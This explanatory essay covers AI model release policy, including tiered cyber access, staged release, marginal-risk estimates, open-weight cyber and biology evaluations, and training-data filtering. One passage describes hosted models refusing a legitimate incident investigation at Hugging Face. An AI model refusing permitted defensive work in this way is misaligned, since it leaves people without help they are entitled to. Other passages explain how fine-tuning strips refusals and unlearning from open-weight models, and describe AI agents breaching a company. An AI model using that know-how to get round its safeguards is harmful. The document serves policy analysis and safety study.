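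By March 2021 GPT-3 was producing about 4.5 billion words a day, far too many for people to read, so OpenAI used software to look for misuse. In April the public learned that some players of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game built on GPT-3, were using it to write sexual stories about children. OpenAI had detected this through its monitoring and asked the game's makers to add a filter. Players complained that the filter invaded their privacy and blocked innocent phrases such as "8-year-old laptop".

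Monitoring worked less well when the text looked harmless. In the summer of 2020 Liam Porr, a student at Berkeley, persuaded a PhD student with access to GPT-3 to run requests for him. For two weeks he posted roughly one self-help article a day without saying that a model had written it, and one reached the top of the forum Hacker News. OpenAI didn't stop him, and the articles would not have looked suspicious to a company that could see the text but not where he posted it.

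OpenAI's advantage over the GPT-2 release was that it could correct its mistakes. In 1980 David Collingridge described a dilemma in controlling technology, which is that people usually discover its effects when it is too late to change course. Hosted access eases the problem because the provider can watch how people use a model and withdraw permission for a use that turns out badly. OpenAI could therefore offer the largest version of GPT-3 immediately and adjust the rules later, whereas it had released GPT-2 one size at a time. (It could not withdraw the ideas in its paper on GPT-3, which other laboratories used to build similar models.)

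A company that bans an established use hurts its own paying customers, so it has a reason to look for a milder remedy. It can also relax its rules as easily as tighten them. In 2021, OpenAI was discouraging other companies from building open-ended chatbots, and in November 2022 it launched ChatGPT.

### Fable, Mythos and vetted users

Anthropic now sells one underlying model under two names, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. The two differ in which requests Anthropic lets the model answer.

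Most people will rarely notice a model's safeguards. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, its safeguards passed a request to a weaker model in fewer than 5% of sessions, and users were told when this happened. Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% on a test of scientific research tasks and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Security specialists have much more to gain from Mythos. Anthropic acknowledges in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) that the safeguards on its general models block most cybersecurity work, including some that is legitimate.

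Anthropic can also lift safeguards in one field and leave them on in another. In June it planned to let selected biologists use the model with the biology and chemistry safeguards removed but the cybersecurity safeguards in place. R&D World reported that by September selected American organisations were getting access to Mythos through an invitation-only life sciences programme. Organisations can now apply to that programme, and the cybersecurity programme has had three levels of access since October.

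Fable's safeguards control copying as well as use. If they detect an attempt at distillation, the weaker model answers, so a competitor learns less from the replies. Anthropic also keeps records of customers' exchanges with Mythos-class models for 30 days, which helps it spot attacks spread over many requests. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA : Anthropic étend son Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says security specialists get fewer filters in exchange for closer surveillance. Some customers can't easily accept the record-keeping because their records are confidential. Anthropic is preparing a system that would run the automated checks on records stored by the customer.

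In August Anthropic went further and let people benefit from Mythos 5 without being able to give it instructions. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), customers can have the model scan their own code for flaws and suggest patches, but they can't ask it for an attack. This is about as close as any developer has come to the sweet spot that Shevlane thought impossible for published information. A list of flaws in a widely used program would also be useful to an attacker, but this kind of access offers much less scope for misuse than a conversation with the model.

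OpenAI started a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. In April it announced plans to expand it to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. In May, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) set out three levels of access.

| Version | Who could use it | What it allowed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Everyone | General work, with the standard safeguards |
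| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber | Verified defenders | Most defensive work, such as analysing malware and testing patches |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | A limited group of defenders, including those protecting critical infrastructure | Specialised work, such as authorised attacks to test a system, with stronger identity checks and account controls |

Anthropic gives vetted users the same model with fewer safeguards around it. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber to refuse less often, though it did not intend the first version to be significantly more capable than GPT-5.5. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) observed that OpenAI was now focusing less on restricting what its models could do and more on checking who used them.

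### Release and usable access

In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face describes six levels of release, from least to most open: fully closed, staged release, hosted access, API access, downloadable weights and fully open. More open releases let outsiders study a model more thoroughly but make misuse harder for the developer to control. Solaiman treats whether to release a model to selected users or to the general public as a separate choice. She considers limiting downloads to selected users unreliable, since those users can share the weights, though it still creates some barriers.

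She also plotted prominent models released between 2018 and 2022. Developers commonly released models openly until GPT-2, after which they increasingly restricted their language models. Models with fewer than six billion weights still tended to be open, but large companies mostly kept their more powerful models closed.

The gradient helped people see that they had more than two options, but a developer's position on it may reveal little about what a particular person can do with the model. Fable and Mythos are both hosted models with a programming interface, yet a security specialist can do far more with Mythos. Kembery and colleagues propose describing access by which part of the model is shared, what people may do with it, and who those people are. For example, a company might let the public read a model's answers and let government testers fine-tune it. They also worry that a single scale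 suggests that each increase in sharing makes a model slightly more useful, when the effect depends on the model and the task.

Solaiman and colleagues pointed out in *Beyond Release* that people who can download a model may still be unable to afford the hardware to run it. They also need software they know how to operate and a model that suits their purpose, such as one that works in their language. In early 2025 anyone could download DeepSeek's V3, but the recommended processors cost at least $256,000. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was closed, but people could use it for $3 per million tokens (words or parts of words) of input and $15 per million of output. For a small charity with a few thousand letters to summarise, the closed model was much easier to use.

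Connor Leahy, who had once planned to publish his copy of GPT-2, had the same problem at EleutherAI, a group that builds open models. People constantly complained to him that they couldn't use a model the group had released, even though it had only 2.7 billion weights, far fewer than GPT-3. Leahy agreed when Shevlane suggested that a hosted model might in some ways be more open.

Solaiman and colleagues point out that a simple chat window also helps malicious people who lack the skill to install a model themselves. A hosted model is safer than an open one only if the provider's controls catch enough of these people to offset the easier access.

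### Can scientists repeat results on a hosted model?

Hosted models change, and companies eventually withdraw them, so a scientist may be unable to repeat an experiment a year later. With Fable, the safeguards can change as well as the weights. According to IntuitionLabs, which writes about AI for drug research, an update in August 2026 cut by roughly 85% the number of biology requests that fell back to a weaker model. Suppose a scientist gave Fable 200 biology questions in July and the weaker model answered 100 of them. If the update had the same effect on these questions, the weaker model would have answered about 15 at the end of August. The scientist might have recorded a considerably higher score for Fable without a change to its weights.

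IntuitionLabs advises researchers to record the exact version of the model, the time of each request and every fallback, and to repeat any important analysis. This would help another scientist understand why two results differ, but not rerun the original experiment. It also would not help when a model becomes unavailable, as Fable 5 and Mythos 5 did for a time in June because of government export controls.

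Companies could reduce the problem by keeping fixed versions of a model available, along with the safeguards in use at the time, for a stated number of years. Keeping old models running would cost them money. It would also conflict with one of the main reasons for hosting, since a company that discovers an old version is dangerous ought to be able to withdraw it, even if hundreds of papers depend on it. A reasonable compromise would be to close the old version to the public but let approved researchers keep using it. Researchers who run an open-weight model on their own hardware don't face this problem, since nobody else can change their copy.

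Hosted access also limits which experiments researchers can do. GPT-3's users at first got only its answers and a few of the probabilities behind them. OpenAI later added embeddings, lists of numbers that represent how the model has processed a text just before it predicts the next word. Even with this limited access, EleutherAI used its own testing software to work out the sizes of the different versions of GPT-3, which OpenAI had not disclosed. The result was useful to researchers, but it also showed that outsiders can learn more from a hosted model than its owner intends.

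Shevlane suggests that a researcher could send the developer software that examines the inside of a model, and the developer would run it and return the results. A developer could also give approved researchers deeper access if they promised not to share anything that would help someone rebuild the model. He leaves open how far this could go. For example, it may be safe to study the general behaviour of a network's layers but not its individual neurons, which may reveal too much about its design.

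Kembery and colleagues argue that if today's models are fairly safe and later ones are not, researchers should learn as much as they can now. A company so cautious that it turns safety researchers away from a low-risk model may leave them less prepared for a dangerous one.

Under all these arrangements, the company still chooses who may study its product, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. To find out whether a safeguard works, testers need to try to get around it, which companies' rules for ordinary users generally forbid. A tester who succeeds could lose access or face a legal threat.

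One remedy is a safe harbour, a promise by the company not to sue or ban people who test a model in good faith and report what they find. Many software companies already make this promise to security researchers. A safe harbour would protect testers who can already use the model, but it would not oblige the company to admit a critic to a restricted programme. Shevlane therefore suggests that governments could require developers to give outside researchers a minimum level of access. Kembery and colleagues want companies to publish their criteria for widening, narrowing and refusing access, so that outsiders can at least see when a company breaks its own rules.

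### Who should decide who gets access?

The programmes for Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber have given Anthropic and OpenAI a good deal of power over other businesses. Axios pointed out in June 2026 that security companies used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, but now also need access to the best models. A company that is refused access may lose customers to a competitor that gets it. Because Anthropic and OpenAI can keep these models away from attackers and make money from them at the same time, it is hard to tell which motive is behind a particular decision.

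OpenAI has tried to avoid deciding case by case who gets access. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), the company said it was not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It wants to rely on identity checks and other objective criteria, and to automate more of the process over time. This should reduce favouritism and help small organisations that have no contacts at OpenAI. But OpenAI writes the criteria, and a capable researcher without the expected documents may still fail to meet them.

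Shevlane questions the argument that open release would spread power more evenly, because he doubts that the weak would benefit most from many AI technologies. If handcuffs became available to everyone, the police would still be the ones with the legal right to make arrests. Similarly, an employee can't just start using surveillance software on the boss. His argument is convincing for surveillance but less so for a general-purpose language model. A university or a small company can use an open model without special legal authority, and it gains independence from its supplier.

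His other reply is that people use "democratise" to mean either letting everyone use a technology or letting them decide together how others may use it, and open release does only the first. In Wesley Hohfeld's terms, people who download a model gain a freedom but no power over anyone else. Structured access leaves somebody with the power to set rules, and a community could demand a share of that power. Until that happens, users of a hosted model have less freedom than people who download a model, and no more say over the rules.

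A government could give outsiders a say by setting rules for access, much as it forbids shops to sell alcohol to children. Shevlane also suggests a "GitHub for structured access", a central organisation that would host models for many developers and whose expert staff would decide what each group of users may do. This would help university laboratories that can't afford to run a hosted service and now have to choose between publishing their weights and keeping their models to themselves. Leading companies would probably be reluctant to hand over their most valuable weights, and a collection of many developers' weights would attract thieves. An independent body could avoid both problems by deciding on access while the companies kept the weights, but it would then need a way to enforce its decisions.

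In 2026 Anthropic consulted the US government about who should get access to Mythos, and it opened Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. Most of those countries had no comparable say in the decision, even though their hospitals and banks needed the same protection.

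## Does releasing a model help defenders more than attackers?

Supporters of open release often argue that publishing a risky model makes people safer because defenders can study it and prepare. Supporters of staged release and structured access doubt this for the most capable models. Both sides took many of their arguments from computer security, as Shevlane and Dafoe pointed out in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020). OpenAI borrowed the idea of responsible disclosure when it held back GPT-2. Grover's developers drew on the same field to defend publishing their model, which writes fake news articles. They argued that attackers could easily build their own, that defenders needed to study the threat, and that secrecy was no real protection.

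Shevlane and the political scientist Dafoe examined when such arguments hold by comparing how much a publication helps people misuse a technology with how much it helps others protect themselves. They left out accidents and the wider benefits of science, so a publication that helps attackers more than defenders might still be worthwhile.

### Who gains from a publication

An attacker gains nothing from a publication that contains only what they already know or would soon discover. Some attackers can do the research themselves, and others learn from each other. Developers often add that a rival is about to publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe don't accept this as a reason to publish, since every developer in the field could give it. They think researchers should ask what they would want the whole field to do.

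To use a publication, an attacker has to notice it, understand it, and have whatever else the attack requires. A publication therefore makes the most difference to people in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", who can apply the knowledge but could not have discovered it. Who these people are depends on what researchers release. A new idea mostly helps expert groups that had nearly reached it themselves. Code helps people with less skill, and weights help people who can't afford to train a model.

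Releasing a model helps defenders if they learn of a danger they did not know about or get a useful idea for countering it. Some defenders would have worked these things out without the release. Facebook, for example, employs many AI researchers and has to guard its own platform, so it may well discover a threat before most attackers do. The benefit also depends on how many more people start working on a defence once they hear of the problem.

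Even a large effort achieves little if no good defence exists. Some weaknesses come from the basic design of a system, and some attacks are too hard to detect or too powerful to stop. A defence may also be expensive to put in place. For example, fixing a flaw in a door lock can require a locksmith to visit every door that uses it, whereas a company can fix its website for all visitors at once.

The table applies these questions to three cases. Shevlane and Dafoe discussed software flaws, text generators and research on pathogens. The last column extends their argument to a model that answers questions about biology.

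| Question | A flaw in a popular program | A model that writes persuasive text | A model that helps with biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would attackers get it anyway? | Often, because people find new flaws all the time | Some governments would, but small groups may lack the money and expertise | They can find many facts online, but not an expert who answers their questions |
| Can they use it? | Easily, if someone has written the attack code | Yes, with little skill | Only with materials and laboratory skill |
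| Do defenders learn something new? | Yes, the software's maker may not know of the flaw | A little, since the danger is fairly obvious, though they can use the model to train detectors | Some, since researchers can use the model to work on treatments |
| Does a fix exist? | Usually, and it removes the flaw completely | Only in part, because detectors make mistakes | For some diseases, but there is still no vaccine against HIV |
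| How cheaply does it spread? | Very cheaply, through automatic updates | At great cost, if everyone has to become more suspicious of what they read | At great cost, since someone has to make a vaccine and give it to millions of people |

Disclosing a software flaw usually helps defenders more than attackers, because programmers can often write a patch within weeks and computers then install it automatically. Attackers were also quite likely to find the flaw anyway, since finding a flaw is normally easier than making a scientific discovery.

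Few other fields have such an easy remedy. In 2003 a computer-security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from the key to a single door. The only complete remedy was for buildings all over the world to stop using master keys, which are useful. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. Nuclear research is a more extreme case, because the design of a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone shelter from a nuclear attack.

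Many misuses of AI exploit people's habits rather than software flaws. Criminals have impersonated a chief executive on the telephone with an artificial voice, which worked because people recognise each other by voice. Nobody can patch that habit, and few people would want to. Software might detect the fake, but a company would have to run it on ordinary calls, which would mean surveillance, expense and false alarms. Attackers can also adapt to a detector. When Grover's developers discarded the articles their detector caught, the rest were harder to detect, unless they retrained the detector on many of them.

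Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make people less safe "in a significant fraction of cases", and more often than publishing software flaws does. They had not measured any of the factors behind this conclusion, so a developer still has to assess them for each model.

### Models that find software flaws

Publishing a model that finds software flaws can help attackers for longer than publishing a single flaw, even though such a model ought to be the best case for openness, because programmers can patch what it finds. A flaw is no use to an attacker once users have installed the patch, but the model can keep finding new flaws, each of which needs its own patch. Attackers can also use it on programs whose makers aren't checking for flaws.

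Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to defenders first, but checking and patching the flaws it found took time. Anthropic used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and it reported 23,019 possible flaws. By 22 May 2026, reviewers had checked 1,752 of those the model rated as serious and confirmed that 1,587 were real. By the same date, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 projects, which had patched 97 of them (about 6%), according to the company's public count, quoted in a post on the security mailing list Openwall (2026).

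Many of those reports were recent, but businesses that could fix their own code still patched flaws much faster. They used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

A patch protects only the people who install it. Tenable's *Vulnerability Watch* reported that 31% of the more than 22,000 data breaches in Verizon's 2026 study began with an attacker exploiting a software flaw. It also reported that organisations were taking longer to patch than the previous year's median of 32 days. Simulint's *Vulnerability Exploitation Is Now the #1 Way Attackers Get In* put the new median at 43 days and reported that organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on the US government's list of those under attack, down from 38%.

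Suppose a maintainer takes two weeks to write a patch and an organisation takes another 43 days to install it. An attacker who finds the flaw on the same day as the defender then has about eight weeks to use it.

The balance may shift toward defenders over time, because developers can scan new code before they release it, when most attackers can't yet see it. Anthropic expects this to make software much safer eventually, but considers the period before then dangerous. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, cites early polling in which experts increasingly thought AI might favour attackers, at least in the short term. Defenders have to guard against every flaw, because an attacker needs only one that works.

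### Measuring what a release adds

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) developed a method for estimating the marginal risk of open-weight models. Marginal risk is the risk of deliberate misuse beyond what closed models and older technology, such as web search, already make possible. A model that repeats facts about a virus that are on Wikipedia adds little risk, however dangerous the virus is.

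The method has six steps. The table summarises how Kapoor and colleagues applied them to two kinds of misuse in February 2024.

| Step | Finding software flaws automatically | Making sexual images of real people without their consent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat and who is behind it | Hackers, from individuals to groups that work for governments | Individuals and online groups who target people they know or public figures |
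| 2. Describe the existing risk | Attackers have long had automated tools | People used Photoshop and face-swapping software, and one Telegram bot made over 100,000 images of women |
| 3. Describe the existing defences | Defenders use similar tools, and companies pay people who report flaws | Social media companies can remove the images |
| 4. Look for evidence of added risk | No known case of attackers succeeding with an open-weight model | Many cases, because people can fine-tune a model to depict a particular person and share it with non-experts |
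| 5. Ask how easily people can defend against the added risk | Fairly easily, since defenders can use the models too | With difficulty, since many of the models run on a phone or laptop |
| 6. State the uncertainties and assumptions | Defenders will keep their better access to the best tools | People will go on misusing existing models, even if new ones have strong safeguards |
| Marginal risk | Low | Considerable |

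Kapoor and colleagues then checked seven earlier studies, each on a different misuse, and found that six had not fully covered these steps. The studies on phishing, cyberattacks, disinformation and biological weapons gave no evidence of marginal risk. The biological weapons study showed that open-weight models could provide accurate information about pathogens capable of causing a pandemic, but people could already find that information online. The gaps don't prove that the studies were wrong, but they help explain why researchers disagreed so much, since each study examined a different part of the problem.

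The low rating for software flaws was reasonable in 2024, but the main assumption behind it now looks doubtful. In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, matched the restricted Claude Mythos 5 at attacking simulated company networks, according to *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026).

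Developers now use marginal risk to justify releases. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that another open-weight model already scored about as well as gpt-oss-120b on most of the company's biology tests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI fine-tuned the model as an attacker might, training it on tasks related to creating biological threats, with access to a web browser, and on hacking exercises. The fine-tuned version still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" threshold. The paper concludes that gpt-oss might slightly increase what open-weight models could do in biology, and the results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

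A model can add little marginal risk and still be highly capable. Zhang points out that on a test of practical laboratory knowledge, gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model. The best models on that test, some of them open-weight, were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. The comparison showed that gpt-oss added little to what was already available, but it did not establish that the existing models were safe.

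Z.AI, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, wrote the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) with the AI safety organisation Concordia AI. The framework recommends stricter checks for models that are closer to the best closed ones. A model that surpasses them should get the most intensive testing and an outside audit, while one well below them needs only simplified tests. Z.AI also released GLM-5.3 in stages. Vetted security partners tested it first, then more people got hosted access, and the weights came last.

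One drawback of a moving baseline is that, as the best closed models improve, an open-weight model could fall well below them and still do everything that worried people a year earlier. Under these guidelines, it might then get only the simplified tests. That would be sensible if defenders had used the year to prepare, but comparing models doesn't show whether they had.

### When small increases add up

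In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) object that successive releases can add up to a large increase in risk even if each one looks acceptable. For example, if ten developers each release a model that adds 5% to the risk already present, the total risk rises to 1.05¹⁰, or about 1.63, times its original level, an increase of about 63%.

Successive releases don't always add to the risk. A new model adds none if it only lets the same criminals do what they could already do with the last one. Defences may also improve. If each of ten releases raised the risk by 5% and better defences then cut it by 5%, the risk would end up about 2.5% lower than at the start, because each release would multiply it by 1.05 × 0.95, or 0.9975.

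The objection applies mainly to how developers choose a baseline. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with the open-weight models of the time, and the next developer can compare its model with gpt-oss. Shevlane and Dafoe would not allow this, because they reject the argument that a publication adds only a little to existing work. But if developers ignored existing models altogether, they would have to treat a model as a new danger even if it only duplicated an existing one and added no risk.

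A reasonable compromise would be to compare a new model with both the latest models and those available on a fixed date. In the example, the tenth developer would have to report both 5% and 63%. Tse and colleagues accept that small risks compound, and they want developers to review periodically whether the total calls for a different threshold.

Even a careful estimate of marginal risk isn't enough to decide whether to release a model. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't weigh the risk against the benefits, or count what people lose if a developer withholds the model. The method also covers only dangers that somebody has already thought of.

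### Abusive imagery and biology

The clearest evidence of harm from open-weight models concerns abusive imagery. Kapoor and colleagues cite several incidents in which people used these models to make sexual images of others without consent, and modified open-weight generators have since become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. These cases show that the harm is real, and sometimes which tool people used, but not how much open weights have increased it. Bengio and colleagues note that there is still little systematic data on how common or severe such abuse is.

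Defenders get little from these models. A social media company can remove a known image without having the model that made it, and other people may have seen or copied the image before the company removes it.

In biology, the evidence comes mostly from tests. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (July 2025) wrote that the world had not yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but warned against taking this as evidence of safety. They have a good point, because a few years without a disaster reveal very little about the risk of rare ones. Suppose a release doubled the yearly chance of a biological attack from 1% to 2%. The chance of a year without an attack would fall only from 99% to 98%, so nobody could tell from one such year whether the release had raised the risk.

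Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 that found language models did not give people significantly better access to the information needed for a biological attack than the internet did. Those results don't apply to later models. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

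A written test measures how well a model answers questions, but not whether a novice could follow its advice in a laboratory. Researchers can test this more directly with an uplift trial, in which some people attempt a task with the model's help and others attempt it without. Even then, they have to use a harmless task in place of the real one.

Most of the benefits for defenders are also still to come. AI may speed up work on treatments and help health agencies detect outbreaks earlier. But Bengio and colleagues cite a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. Defenders could also do much of their work with hosted models, so these benefits are only a partial argument for publishing weights.

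### Cybersecurity

Researchers have much more evidence on cybersecurity, but it is mixed. In tests that AISI published in July 2026, GLM-5.2 did about as well as leading closed models from several months earlier. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, safeguards barely hindered the testers. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused a task, they asked again. One long attempt at a simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, though V4-Pro didn't get as far.

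In the December tests, Kimi K3.1 Pro completed an attack on a small company network in three of ten attempts, and Claude Mythos 5 did so in two. Ten attempts are too few to say which is better. Kimi refused none of the tasks, and each successful attack cost about $42. Neither model broke into the institute's hardest network.

Results depend heavily on the choice of test. NIST, the US standards agency, had tested whether an earlier model, Kimi K3, could turn software flaws into working attacks. In 41 attempts, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of attack, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. The models best at hacking succeeded 20 times on average.

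These tests show what a model can do by itself, and therefore what someone with little skill might do with it, but not whether anyone has done so. The simulated networks also had no staff trying to stop the attack, so the results may not apply to a well-defended company.

Statistics on real attacks are more reassuring, since attackers so far don't seem to exploit flaws found with AI more often than other flaws. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* counted 1,061 flaws found with the help of AI. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, which is close to the 1.4% for all flaws. VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited one of 126 published flaws from Project Glasswing.

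But these figures leave out the cases that matter most for open weights, because an attacker who finds a flaw with a downloaded model has no reason to report it. VulnCheck's count also doesn't show which tools attackers used. The share of flaws that attackers exploit fell from 1.9% a year earlier, but it can fall just because people report more flaws. Rapid7, another security company, found that the number of newly disclosed, high-severity flaws under attack rose from 71 to 146 in 2025.

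Sceptics about the danger point out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests and that its launch caused no catastrophe, as Epoch AI reports. But OpenAI hosts GPT-5.5 and can watch for misuse, so the launch is weak evidence of what would happen if anyone could download the model.

Individual attacks can be better evidence if investigators can identify the model. *AI-powered campaign steals 50k secrets from 400 orgs* (Cimpanu, 2026) describes attackers who stole more than 50,000 passwords, keys and similar secrets from over 400 organisations. The case shows that criminals use AI on a large scale. To count it as harm from open weights, investigators would need to know that the attackers used an open-weight model and could not have done the same with a hosted one.

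An intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows why it is risky to guess what kind of model is behind an attack. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), AI agents got in through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and spread to several groups of the company's computers over a weekend. At first the company did not know whether the agents ran on an open-weight model or a hosted one. OpenAI later said that the intrusion was driven by a combination of its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model it had not yet released, according to Fortune (2026).

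The same incident is the best-documented example of open weights helping a defender. Hugging Face's staff wanted a model to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the agents. They first tried Anthropic's hosted Opus and Fable models, which refused much of the work because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator with samples of attack code from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on their own computers and finished in hours what would usually have taken days.

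This is only one case, and Hugging Face benefits from telling it because its business is hosting open models. Anthropic could also have prevented the problem by approving Hugging Face's security staff in advance for a version with fewer safeguards. But many organisations won't think to apply until they are under attack, when even a two-day wait is long. Even with approval, they would have to send the attackers' data, including any stolen passwords, to another company.

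## Can dangerous abilities be taken out before release, and stay out?

Hugging Face's staff could run GLM-5.2 on their own computers in an emergency, and attackers could run it on theirs. Deciding whether to release a model would be easier if developers could remove the abilities that help attackers and publish the rest. Universities and small companies would still get weights to study and adapt, and people worried about misuse would have much less to object to. But the removal would have to last, because a developer can't repeat it on copies that other people have downloaded.

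Scientific publishing deals with mistakes partly through corrections and retractions. When a journal retracts a paper over a serious error, its claims lose influence as readers stop trusting them, but a dangerous model works just as well after its developer has disowned it. Tse and colleagues point out that faults also spread, because many people may build their own models from the same flawed weights.

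### Refusing to help and being unable to help

A model may score zero on a test of dangerous knowledge either because it has learned to refuse such questions or because it lacks the knowledge to answer them. If someone later trains it to comply, it remains harmless only in the second case.

One of OpenAI's tests asks for long written answers about creating a biological threat, and human experts score about 20% on it. According to Wallace and colleagues, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored zero because it refused to answer. After they fine-tuned it to comply and trained it further in biology, it scored higher than the experts. They also found that fine-tuning could bring refusals of unsafe requests close to zero without lowering the model's scores on general science questions.

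Refusals are fragile because training a model to refuse changes its responses but removes little of the underlying knowledge. Casper and colleagues report that people have already made thousands of open-weight language models with the safeguards disabled. People who lack the skill to do this can download an altered version. Safeguards can also weaken by accident, as may happen when a hospital fine-tunes a model on ordinary medical notes.

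Some researchers have tried to make a finished model forget dangerous knowledge, which they call unlearning. The inventors of unlearning methods often report that the methods withstand fine-tuning on thousands of examples. But according to Casper and colleagues, even the best methods lasted only several hundred training steps when other researchers attacked them. Methods that lasted longer usually made the model less fluent or less knowledgeable in general.

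### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Removing knowledge from a trained model is so hard that a developer might do better to leave it out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. They trained one model on an unfiltered collection of text. For the others, they first removed documents that seemed related to biological threats.

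The filter first checked each document against a long list of technical terms and passed the roughly 91% that contained fewer than two of them. In the strictest version, the team discarded the rest, including many harmless documents. In another version, a small AI classifier reviewed some of the flagged documents and restored those it classified as safe. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training, so cost alone would not stop a large company from doing it.

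The team tested what the models had learned with expert-written questions about related but fairly harmless biology. Each question had four possible answers, and the team found that always picking the longest one would score 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. They therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also ran a harder version in which the model never saw the choices side by side. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

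The team then tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed. The filtering withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million words or word fragments of relevant text, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biological threats quickly undid one of those safeguards, but it did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of such threats.

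These results are impressive, but 10,000 steps is not a high barrier. The attack took about 17 hours on two processors, and O'Brien and colleagues admit that someone who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands more. They think an attacker would have more trouble finding good training material. Theirs came from a research project that had spent over $200,000 on its datasets and tests, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. That difficulty may well deter a lone amateur, but it would protect much less against a government laboratory, or against anyone once a suitable dataset was online.

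Filtering also did not stop the models from using the missing information when someone supplied it. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the relevant summary. One of the safeguards added after training made the models worse at using such passages, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

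This is a serious weakness now that models routinely search the web. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person could use the same search engine without the model, so the model might add little. That is true of a question that one summary can answer, but it is less convincing for a project that requires finding and combining hundreds of papers, because experts know better than novices what to look for. Casper and colleagues suspect that the same holds for models, but they knew of no direct test on large ones.

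Filtering also works better for some things than for others. When researchers removed abusive or otherwise harmful text from training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is because rudeness and a willingness to help with crimes don't depend on precise knowledge. By contrast, a model can learn the precise details of a laboratory procedure only from the few documents that describe it.

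Even in biology, it matters how much the developer removes. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, trained Evo 2, its open model of DNA, without the genomes of viruses that infect humans and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus. Boyi Wei and colleagues reported in 2025 that fine-tuning could quickly restore some of the missing ability. One likely reason is that Evo 2 had already learned so much about other genomes that it needed few examples of the missing ones. Casper and colleagues conclude from the research so far that filtering is more durable when it covers a whole field of science or engineering rather than a narrow topic.

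It is uncertain how far the *Deep Ignorance* results apply to leading models. The models in the study were small even by 2025 standards, and the team tested them only on short questions. A much larger model might learn a fact from a single document that the filter missed, or work it out from ordinary chemistry and biology.

### Why is hacking harder to remove?

OpenAI had less success with a milder form of filtering. It screened gpt-oss's training data for hazardous material and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. Wallace and colleagues tested the effect by comparing gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model that was about as good on general tests but was trained on the full datasets. After they trained both models not to refuse, gpt-oss did about as well as o4-mini on biology. This doesn't contradict *Deep Ignorance*, because a model trained on half the documents on a subject can still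 learn most of it.

Moonshot AI tried to limit the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, by removing material related to cyberattacks from its training data. It did this so that the release would not extend what freely available models could do. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of Moonshot's own test, in which models try to exploit real software flaws.

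| Model | Share of tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

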